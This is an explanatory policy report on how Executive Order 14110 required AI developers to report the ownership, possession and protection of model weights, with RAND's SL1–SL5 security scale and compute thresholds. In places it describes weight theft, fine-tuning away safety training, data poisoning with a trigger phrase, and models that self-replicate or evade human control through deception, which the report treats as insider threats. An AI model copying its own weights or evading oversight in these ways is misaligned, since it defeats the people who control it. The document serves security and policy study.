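# Reporting on the Custody and Security of AI Model Weights under the 2023 US Executive Order

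## Model weights and the 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but one provision, section 4.2, affected private companies. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their work, including who owned and possessed the models' weights and how the developers protected them. Before then, developers had only promised the White House that they would protect their weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when the regulation that would have made the reports routine was still a proposal.

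### What model weights are

A large AI model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them layer by layer with a vast set of stored numbers called weights, and produces a prediction from which it builds the answer. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs become useful. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs".

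A model can have several sets of weights. The *Glossary* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, lists weights from the main training run, from intermediate checkpoints (snapshots that developers save during training), and from fine-tuned versions, which have had further training for a particular purpose. These files may be stored in different places under different protection, so the question of who holds a model's weights may have more than one answer.

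The research organization RAND (2024) produced the fullest public study of how to protect model weights, interviewing 32 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND estimated that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage. It also collected estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of years of processor time, along with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now old, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering for a frontier model.

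Someone who steals the finished weights avoids nearly all of that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, meaning the layout of the model before training. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The half-cent figure makes running the model look slightly easier than it is, since a model of this size needs a good deal of specialized hardware. This limits who could run a stolen model at home, but it doesn't stop a thief from selling the model or posting it online.

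RAND gave a practical reason for concentrating on weights rather than developers' other secrets. In its view, weights are a developer's most valuable asset and also among the easier ones to protect. Weight files are large, which makes their transfer easier to notice, and most employees can do their work through an interface that lets them use the model without copying it. An architecture is harder to protect because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

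### What a stolen copy allows

Customers of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can log or filter these exchanges, refuse requests, or close accounts. A person with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where none of those controls apply. RAND considered abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" to be "eminently feasible" once someone has the weights.

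Some safeguards remain in a copy of the weights, because developers also train models to decline certain requests and that training is part of the weights. These safeguards are weak against someone who can edit the file. According to *AI Security Priorities*, researchers have shown that fine-tuning on relatively few examples can remove them while the model keeps its full capabilities, and a thief could then pass the unrestricted version on to others. NTIA similarly said that when developers publish a model's weights, users can remove superficial safeguards and run the model with more permissions than its developer intended.

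A developer whose model weights are stolen cannot get them back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for some time, and each copy can be copied again. The developer can secure its own servers but cannot delete the file from somebody else's. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND did not present either leak as the work of a foreign intelligence service, but both show that the loss is permanent. RAND noted that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy of it has no further value.

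In 2023, officials worried about foreign intelligence services. Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already briefed the leading developers on cybersecurity.

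The evidence RAND gathered suggests that the companies could not have resisted an attack very well. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. It also listed simpler steps, such as gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access, and found that leading developers had not yet fully carried them out. RAND noted that people in the field disagree about which models need this protection, or whether any do. Outsiders could not tell from public information which developers had taken which steps, a gap that a reporting requirement might fill.

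### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them, although Presidents have done so since George Washington. Kevin Richards, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains in *Executive Orders* (2021) that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

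The classic illustration is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Courts still use the scale from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against what Congress wants.

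Most of Biden's order directed federal departments to do work such as drafting guidelines or studying risks, which a President can do as manager of the executive branch. But Biden needed a statute to require a private company to hand over information about its most valuable asset. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, and Commerce did so using its powers under the Act. Whether the Act allows this was disputed from early on.

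A company challenging the requirement in court would have sued Commerce because, as Richards explains, the federal law on agency procedure lets courts review what an agency does to carry out an order but does not let them directly review the President's own actions. The instruction to Commerce also depended on continued presidential support, since a later President can generally revoke any earlier order without a vote in Congress. Revoking an order leaves the underlying statute in force.

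### The voluntary commitments of 2023

The government first tried to secure model weights through public promises from AI companies, without using any legal power. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House held a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Seven companies made these promises on 21 July. *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

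There were eight commitments, and the third concerned weights. In the text that the administration published, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. Three measures followed from that:

- only people whose jobs required it would have access to the weights;
- the company would run a program to detect insider threats, as strong as the one protecting its most valuable trade secrets;
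- employees would store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

Nobody defined "appropriately secure". Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of the existing frontier. Read strictly, the promise about weights covered only more powerful future models, not GPT-4.

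The companies also did not promise to tell the government who held copies of their model weights or how they secured them. Of their eight commitments, the second covered sharing information among companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The sixth covered public reports on what new models could and could not do and on the results of safety tests.

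The White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws, rules and oversight would have to follow. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. On 12 September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system" and the commitments as a bridge to government action. It also said that an executive order was on the way.

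### The order and the place of section 4.2

The order Biden signed seven weeks later was far broader than the commitments. It opened with eight principles, covering safety and security, competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. It then assigned a long series of tasks to agencies, many due within a set number of days after the signing.

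Section 4 covered the first principle, safety and security. Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, 270 days to write guidelines for secure development and for red-team testing, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous capabilities. Later parts dealt with critical infrastructure, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and with the labeling of AI-generated content. Nearly all of the work in these parts fell to the government itself.

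Section 4.2, "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", was different because it imposed requirements on companies. Its two parts had separate legal bases. The first relied on the Defense Production Act and covered anyone with a very large computing cluster and developers of what the order called dual-use foundation models (broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health). It required these developers to report on their training plans, their red-team results and the custody of their model weights. The second relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. The two parts are easy to confuse because both involved reports to Commerce about large training runs, but only the first covered the custody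 of weights.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. The White House announced on 29 January that agencies had finished all their 90-day tasks. On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports, and it took comments until 11 October. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

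## What developers had to report about their weights

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order required developers to report on training (clause A), the custody and protection of model weights (clause B), and safety tests (clause C). The duty applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one, and the amount of computation used in training determined which models counted. The White House text required these companies to supply information, reports or records "on an ongoing basis", so a developer that moved its weights to a new host after its first report would presumably have had to report the move.

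### Training, weights and safety tests

Clause (A) required developers to report their current and planned work on training or otherwise producing dual-use foundation models, so the government could learn about a model before its final weights existed. They also had to describe the physical and digital protections that kept the training process intact against "sophisticated threats", a phrase the order did not define.

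The order used the word "integrity" for what these protections secured. In computer security, a system has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission. An attacker could, for instance, plant examples in the training data that make the finished model misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The developer would still hold the only copy of the weights, but the model would have a fault planted by someone else. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies, compare outside data to hardware parts, since both can carry an attack from further up the supply chain. They consider the best available defenses against malicious data insufficient to stop sophisticated adversaries. A developer answering candidly under clause (A) in 2024 would probably have reported the same weakness.

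The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collected the reports for Commerce, gave a military reason for its interest. In the Federal Register notice of its proposed rule, it wrote that hostile actors could disable or manipulate these models, and that the government would find it hard to rely on a model without knowing how well it could withstand such an attack.

Clause (B) was mainly about theft. It required developers to report who owned and who possessed the weights of "any" dual-use foundation models, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures "taken" to protect them. The word "taken" suggests measures already in place, whereas clause (A) expressly included plans. Clause (B) also did not specify an adversary, so a developer could describe its security measures without stating whether they would stop an amateur or an intelligence service.

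The risks of tampering and theft overlap. Someone who breaks into the system that stores the finished weights may be able to change the file as well as copy it, and a duty to describe how the developer protected its weights covers both dangers.

Clause (C) covered the results of red-team testing and the safety measures that developers took in connection with it. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until that guidance existed, developers had to include the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects:

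- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

This interim wording did not require a developer to run a test that it had not already chosen to run.

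Tests for self-replication overlap with custody, because a model has to copy its weights to another machine to replicate. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might try this as a form of insider threat, and note that defenses against foreign states also help against it. The other test results indicate how much harm a theft could do. A model could meet the order's definition of dual-use even if it was provided to customers with safeguards, which a thief may be able to remove.

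### Ownership and possession

The order defined a model weight, but neither it nor the rule that BIS proposed in 2024 defined ownership or possession. In ordinary usage, owning the weights means having legal rights over them, such as the right to sell them, license them or order their deletion, while possessing them means having a copy.

The owner and the possessor of model weights are often different. A cloud company stores files that belong to its customers. A bank or government agency might run a developer's model on its own machines under a license, which would give it a copy of weights it does not own. Someone who stole the weights would also possess them, but without any right to them.

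Information about who owned the weights could reveal a risk before anyone transferred them. For example, a foreign partner might have a contractual right to receive them later. RAND includes investments and grants among the ways to gain access to a developer's weights. An investor could promote a collaboration that gives another institution access, and the developer might not realize that an adversary had arranged it. But clause (B) covered ownership of the weights, and a developer could apparently have answered it without naming its own shareholders.

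Possession matters more directly for theft, because a thief needs only one badly protected copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 attack methods and notes that such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Even at the second of the five security levels in RAND's report, researchers may have made copies on other company servers that the developer doesn't track. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Some developers might therefore have had to search their own networks to answer clause (B) accurately.

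### An invented example

Suppose an American company called Larkfield has trained one model that meets the order's definition. It keeps a master copy in its own data center in Ohio. During training it saved 30 checkpoints, which are still on a storage system for researchers. It serves customers from encrypted copies on a cloud provider's machines in Virginia and Oregon. Its subsidiary in Dublin has another copy, which it fine-tuned for European customers.

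| Copy | Owner | Possessor | Protections to describe | What the order leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master copy in Ohio | Larkfield | Larkfield | Guards, encryption, access logs, control of the keys | Little |
| 30 checkpoints | Larkfield | Larkfield, including any researcher with a private copy | Limits on copying, searches for stray copies | Whether the weights of an unfinished model count |
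| Copies in Virginia and Oregon | Larkfield | The cloud provider, while Larkfield holds the keys | The provider's building security, encryption, protection while the model runs | Whether a host possesses weights that it cannot read |
| Fine-tuned copy in Dublin | Larkfield or the subsidiary, depending on their contract | The subsidiary | Staff vetting, local access rules, security of the transfer | Whether this is a separate model with its own entry |

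A developer answering in full would state, for each of the four rows, who owned the copy, who held it, who controlled the keys and who could make more copies. The developer would also describe the protections at each place, because the guards in Ohio don't protect the file in Dublin.

The order did not expressly require this much detail. Larkfield might have argued that it was enough to report, in one sentence, that it owned the weights and that it, its subsidiary and a cloud provider possessed them. Clause (B) did not mention the location of weights, whereas the neighboring provision required anyone who had a large computing cluster to report its "existence and location".

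The cloud provider's reports would not have supplied the missing information. Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to developers, so a company that only hosted Larkfield's model had no duty under it to report the copies. If its cluster was large enough, the provider had to report the cluster's location and computing power, but not whose weights were on it. The duty was less clear for a provider that also developed its own dual-use models, because clause (B) referred to the weights of "any" such models, which could be read to include a rival's weights on the provider's servers.

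The Dublin copy raises a similar problem. BIS proposed to apply its rule to American companies "including foreign branches". A branch is part of the company, but a subsidiary is usually a separate company under the law of the country where it operates. The Dublin subsidiary might therefore have had no duty to report, but Larkfield would still have had to include the subsidiary's copy in its own answer, because it had to report who possessed its model's weights.

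### Which files counted as weights

A checkpoint consists of weights, like the finished model, but clause (B) covered only the weights of dual-use foundation models. An early checkpoint may not be capable of anything dangerous, while one from the last day of training may be almost as good as the finished model. Clause (A) would have required Larkfield to report the training itself, but not who held the checkpoints.

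The case for including fine-tuned versions is stronger. The order's definition extended to models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at dangerous tasks, and BIS's proposed definition of training included fine-tuning. But a large developer may have hundreds of fine-tuned versions, and the order did not specify whether each needed its own entry or one entry could cover a family.

Encrypted copies are harder to classify. A host with an encrypted file and no key cannot use the model, so one could argue that it does not have the weights. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which puts a readable copy on the host's hardware. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by protecting data inside the processor while it is being processed. Experts interviewed by RAND strongly agreed that this was an important next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged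 in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use.

A developer that reported only complete, full-precision copies of its weights could have left out compressed or partial copies that would be useful to a thief. RAND notes that a model can still perform reasonably well when each weight is stored in four bits, which would shrink a one-terabyte file of 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes. RAND also warns that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

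Commerce could have settled all of these points by putting precise questions to developers, and the order left it free to do so.

### A description without a minimum standard

A developer could comply with clause (B) by accurately describing its protections, however weak they were. Section 4.2 made reporting compulsory but did not require a particular kind of encryption or a limit on the number of employees with access. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had gone further, because the companies had promised to restrict access to their weights and to run programs against insider threats, but the order left those measures voluntary.

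Section 4.1 instructed NIST to write only guidance on secure development practices for dual-use foundation models. RAND studied how governments enforce security in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements that such systems need: capable institutions and leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Clause (B) contained no security requirements and no procedure for checking a developer's description against its actual systems.

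The government had reasons not to impose a standard in 2023. Even in 2024, the experts in RAND's study of model weights agreed only about the basic levels of security. Some insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also warned that a very prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. Requiring developers to describe their existing protections would at least have let the government learn about them before deciding which protections to require.

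Descriptions can also help a buyer. BIS wrote that the answers would help the government determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defense. The law blog Inside Government Contracts made the same point to defense contractors, and added that the answers might reveal security gaps that the government would be willing to help close.

However, descriptions are hard to compare. If one developer wrote ten pages about its encryption and another wrote a paragraph about its guards, an official would have trouble telling which weights were safer. RAND observed that organizations without a common reference point can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires.

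### Grading an answer by type of attacker

RAND's report set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the protections of SL1 and SL2. RAND published the full scale after both the order and the January 2024 survey, and the order did not depend on it. An answer under clause (B) could have been much more informative if it had used such a scale.

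| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of RAND's measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypt the weights and log access to them |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; prevent or search for copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places; require several people to approve each full copy |
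| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Keep weights on physically separate systems; use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

With this scale, Larkfield could have reported that its master copy met SL3 and the copy in Dublin met SL2. An official would then have known that the Dublin copy would be easier for a criminal syndicate to steal. The overall grade depends on the least protected copy, so a list of possessors and a description of protections are more useful together than separately.

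Some of RAND's measures also include numbers that a developer could report and an inspector could check. At SL3, no more than 20 people can make copies of the weights. One option at that level lets approved researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits the server's output to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave the server, or about 71 years if a thief first compressed it to a quarter of its size.

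RAND wrote that the levels should inform a security team's judgment, not replace it, and did not intend them as a legal standard. Its experts disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights. RAND excluded tampering with training data, so a developer could use a grade on this scale to answer clause (B) but not clause (A).

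AI companies and researchers continued to use the scale after the order was revoked. In March 2025, security specialists founded a nonprofit task force to make SL5 achievable, and Thiergart and colleagues published its first draft standard in March 2026. The draft is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed does not imply endorsement.

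Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how quickly data can leave. Larkfield would have to carry its model's weights to a new enclave in Dublin on an encrypted drive. The draft covers tampering as well as theft, so it addresses the subjects of both clause (A) and clause (B).

Two RAND reports extend the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to research ideas and methods, which are harder to isolate than a weight file because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for SL5 facilities where developers could run trained models.

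The European Union has since written guidance that fills two of the gaps in clause (B). In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers who follow the code keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models, rather than the report to the government that clause (B) called for. They also specify which attackers their protections are meant to stop.

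### Openly released weights

Section 4.2 did not exempt developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. If an open model met the order's definition and the computing threshold, its developer had to report on it in the same way as the developer of a closed model.

After publication, however, nobody could list everyone who possessed the weights. The developer might know how many times people had downloaded the file from its own page, but it could not know who had passed copies on. It could report only its ownership of the weights, the publication date and the license. An account of its security measures would also have little value by then.

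Clause (B) still mattered before release, when a thief could obtain the model before the developer had finished testing it or decided whether to publish it. It also applied to any covered models the developer kept private. The other two clauses arguably mattered more for open models than for closed ones. If someone had tampered with the training, everyone who downloaded the model would receive the fault, and the developer could not recall a released model if a red-team test later showed that it was dangerous. The European code explicitly ends a developer's commitment to protect a model's weights when the developer publishes or securely deletes them.

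Section 4.6 of Biden's order dealt separately with policy on widely available weights. It stated that they could bring substantial benefits to innovation as well as substantial security risks, and it directed Commerce to consult the public and report to the President. Commerce's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July, concluded that the evidence at the time could not establish either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they would never be justified.

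NTIA therefore recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and monitor the risks. Its *Recommendations* call for officials to collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds for specific risks, and act if a model crosses them. Possible actions ranged from safeguards outside the models, such as controls on dangerous physical materials, to a ban on publishing certain weights. NTIA wanted to keep the option of a ban and noted that one would work best before a dangerous capability appeared in an open model, because the capability might be impossible to remove afterward.

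NTIA proposed judging how much time officials had by measuring the "policymaking runway", the delay between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its first appearance in an open one. Evidence about closed models would give early warning about open ones, and NTIA recommended that the government require audits of some closed models where it had the authority. It also acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

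## Which companies, models and computing clusters were covered

The order used two tests for models, one based on dangerous abilities and the other on the number of computing operations used in training. Under a separate test for computing clusters, it covered organizations with enough hardware to train such a model, whether or not they were training one.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

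A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under section 3(k) of the White House text, a dual-use foundation model had to meet five conditions:

- it learned from broad data;
- it generally used self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data itself, such as the next word, without labels written by people;
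- it had at least tens of billions of parameters, most of which are weights;
- it worked across a wide range of contexts;
- it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. The model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Or it might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which could happen without a malicious user.

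A developer can check the first four conditions against its plans, but it has to test the model to check the fifth. The order also didn't define "high levels of performance" or "serious risk". A company therefore couldn't be certain before training whether its model would qualify, which is presumably why section 4.2 covered "potential" dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for who had to report, and provided interim numerical thresholds until then.

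### The thresholds for models

Under the interim threshold, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in total. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore passes 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens, while one with 20 billion would need more than 800 trillion. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) Almost any general model above the computing threshold would also have been large enough for the definition.

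A biological model with 7 billion parameters passes the threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, but it is too small to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. DNA alone also may not be the "broad data" that the definition requires. The duties in section 4.2(a) concerned dual-use foundation models, whereas section 4.2(b) covered "any model" above its thresholds. If a biological model had to meet the definition as well as pass the threshold, the rule would have covered very few biological models, so the drafters probably meant the threshold to be enough by itself.

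### The threshold for clusters

A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single datacenter, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so two machines counted as linked if data could pass between them through others. This threshold measured speed, and dividing the model threshold by it gives the shortest time in which such a cluster could train a covered model:

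10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters run below their theoretical peak, partly because chips wait for data from one another. At 40% of peak, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A biological model would reach 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes at peak and 42 minutes at 40%.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The table shows how long smaller clusters would need to reach 10^26 operations.

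| Peak speed (operations per second) | Approximate number of H100s | Time at peak | Time at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 23 days | 58 days |
| 2.5 × 10^19 | 25,000 | 46 days | 116 days |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 116 days | 289 days |

A company with 50,000 H100s could therefore train a covered model in about two months on a cluster that it might not have to report. The reporting requirement is unclear because the order did not specify which kind of arithmetic to count. The chip performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which would put 50,000 of them at the threshold.

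### What the proposed rule would have changed

BIS set out new technical conditions in its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

| | Order's interim conditions | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
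| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | A separate survey, with the same threshold |
| Network speed in a cluster | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of a cluster | A single datacenter | No condition |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Who reports | Companies for models; any person or organization for clusters | "Covered U.S. persons" |

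Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have closed a loophole. Under the order, a company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two datacenters and trained one model across both without either site reaching the computing threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. The proposed rule would have counted the two sites together if a fast enough network joined them. Raising the network speed threshold would have narrowed coverage, since a cluster with 200 Gbit/s connections would no longer have counted. BIS did not explain why it chose 300 Gbit/s.

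BIS made two other changes to how computation is counted. It excluded the speed "with sparsity", a higher figure that manufacturers often advertise for chips that can skip multiplications by zero. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could have halved its total by counting each pair as one.

The change from a model's total training to a "training run" made it unclear whether separate stages of training count together. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold, though neither stage does alone. BIS counted both stages as training but did not specify whether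 they make one run. California's later law, as the California Department of Technology quotes it, expressly adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked BIS for consistent guidance on how to measure and report computation.

### Who counted as a covered U.S. person

The proposed rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and any individual located in the United States. An American company would have had to report a large cluster in Malaysia. A French company apparently would not have had to report one in Texas, because the location clause covered only individuals. If the French company had a subsidiary formed under Texas law, the subsidiary would have been covered.

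BIS also defined "company" broadly enough to include universities, research centers and any other organized group. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a technology policy think tank, warned that this kind of reporting would work poorly for open-source projects. Contributors often work informally and across borders, and it may be unclear who owns or possesses the resulting model. The problem would have been rare at the threshold of 10^26 operations, since few informal groups can use 100,000 chips for a month, but it would become more serious if Commerce lowered the threshold.

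BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) summarized this as no more than 15. BIS wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the requirement then mainly concerned models that companies were still training or planning. BIS made the estimate to show that the rule would not burden small businesses, and it did not name the companies.

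### Companies that held someone else's weights

Only developers had to report on model weights. Others who held weights did not, and the reporting test for computing clusters could not make up for this because it measured the capacity to train a model, and running one takes far less hardware.

Suppose a bank licenses Larkfield's model and receives a one-terabyte file of weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the bank could load the model on 13 chips, which fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers. The 16 chips in those servers are less than one six-thousandth of a cluster at the threshold. Larkfield would have had to name the bank as a possessor, but an official would have had no report from the bank to check this against.

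The proposed rule was inconsistent about whether owners of large clusters had duties concerning weights. In the explanatory part of the notice, BIS wrote that they had such duties only to the extent that they also developed dual-use foundation models. But under the text of the rule, BIS would send questions to everyone who reported a covered activity, and those questions "must address" the ownership and possession of weights. BIS might have used this wording to ask a cloud provider whose weights were on its machines, and the provider could have answered that the explanation exempted it.

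Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Many owners of large clusters would therefore have reported their hardware without having to provide any information about model weights.

### The argument over computing thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation supported collecting information about the AI industry but objected to using the amount of computation to decide who must report. It argued that a model trained with enormous computation might pose little danger, while a better-designed model trained with less might pose a great deal. It wanted thresholds based on performance, which officials would revise as AI changed. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, also part of Commerce, had published draft guidelines in July 2024 that assessed risk by a model's capabilities.

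*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look, since larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Regulators could require notification first and then evaluations, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures.

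A developer knows before training whether it will cross a computation threshold, because it has to budget for computation in advance. It can only measure performance once there is a model to test, which is too late for a report on planned training or on the security of the training process. A rule can also combine the two approaches, using computation to determine who must notify the government and capability to determine what happens next.

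That answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, since their developers would lose only the time it takes to report, but not the complaint about dangerous models below it, whose developers would never receive any questions. Epoch AI says this second problem has grown because training methods have changed. When the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training accounted for 90% to 99% of the total computation, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, including reinforcement learning for reasoning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Rules often fail to count the computation these methods use. A distilled model can therefore seem to have needed little computation because most of it went into somebody else's model or an earlier one.

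A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. BIS expected its own updates to limit how many more companies had to report.

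### The threshold in 2026

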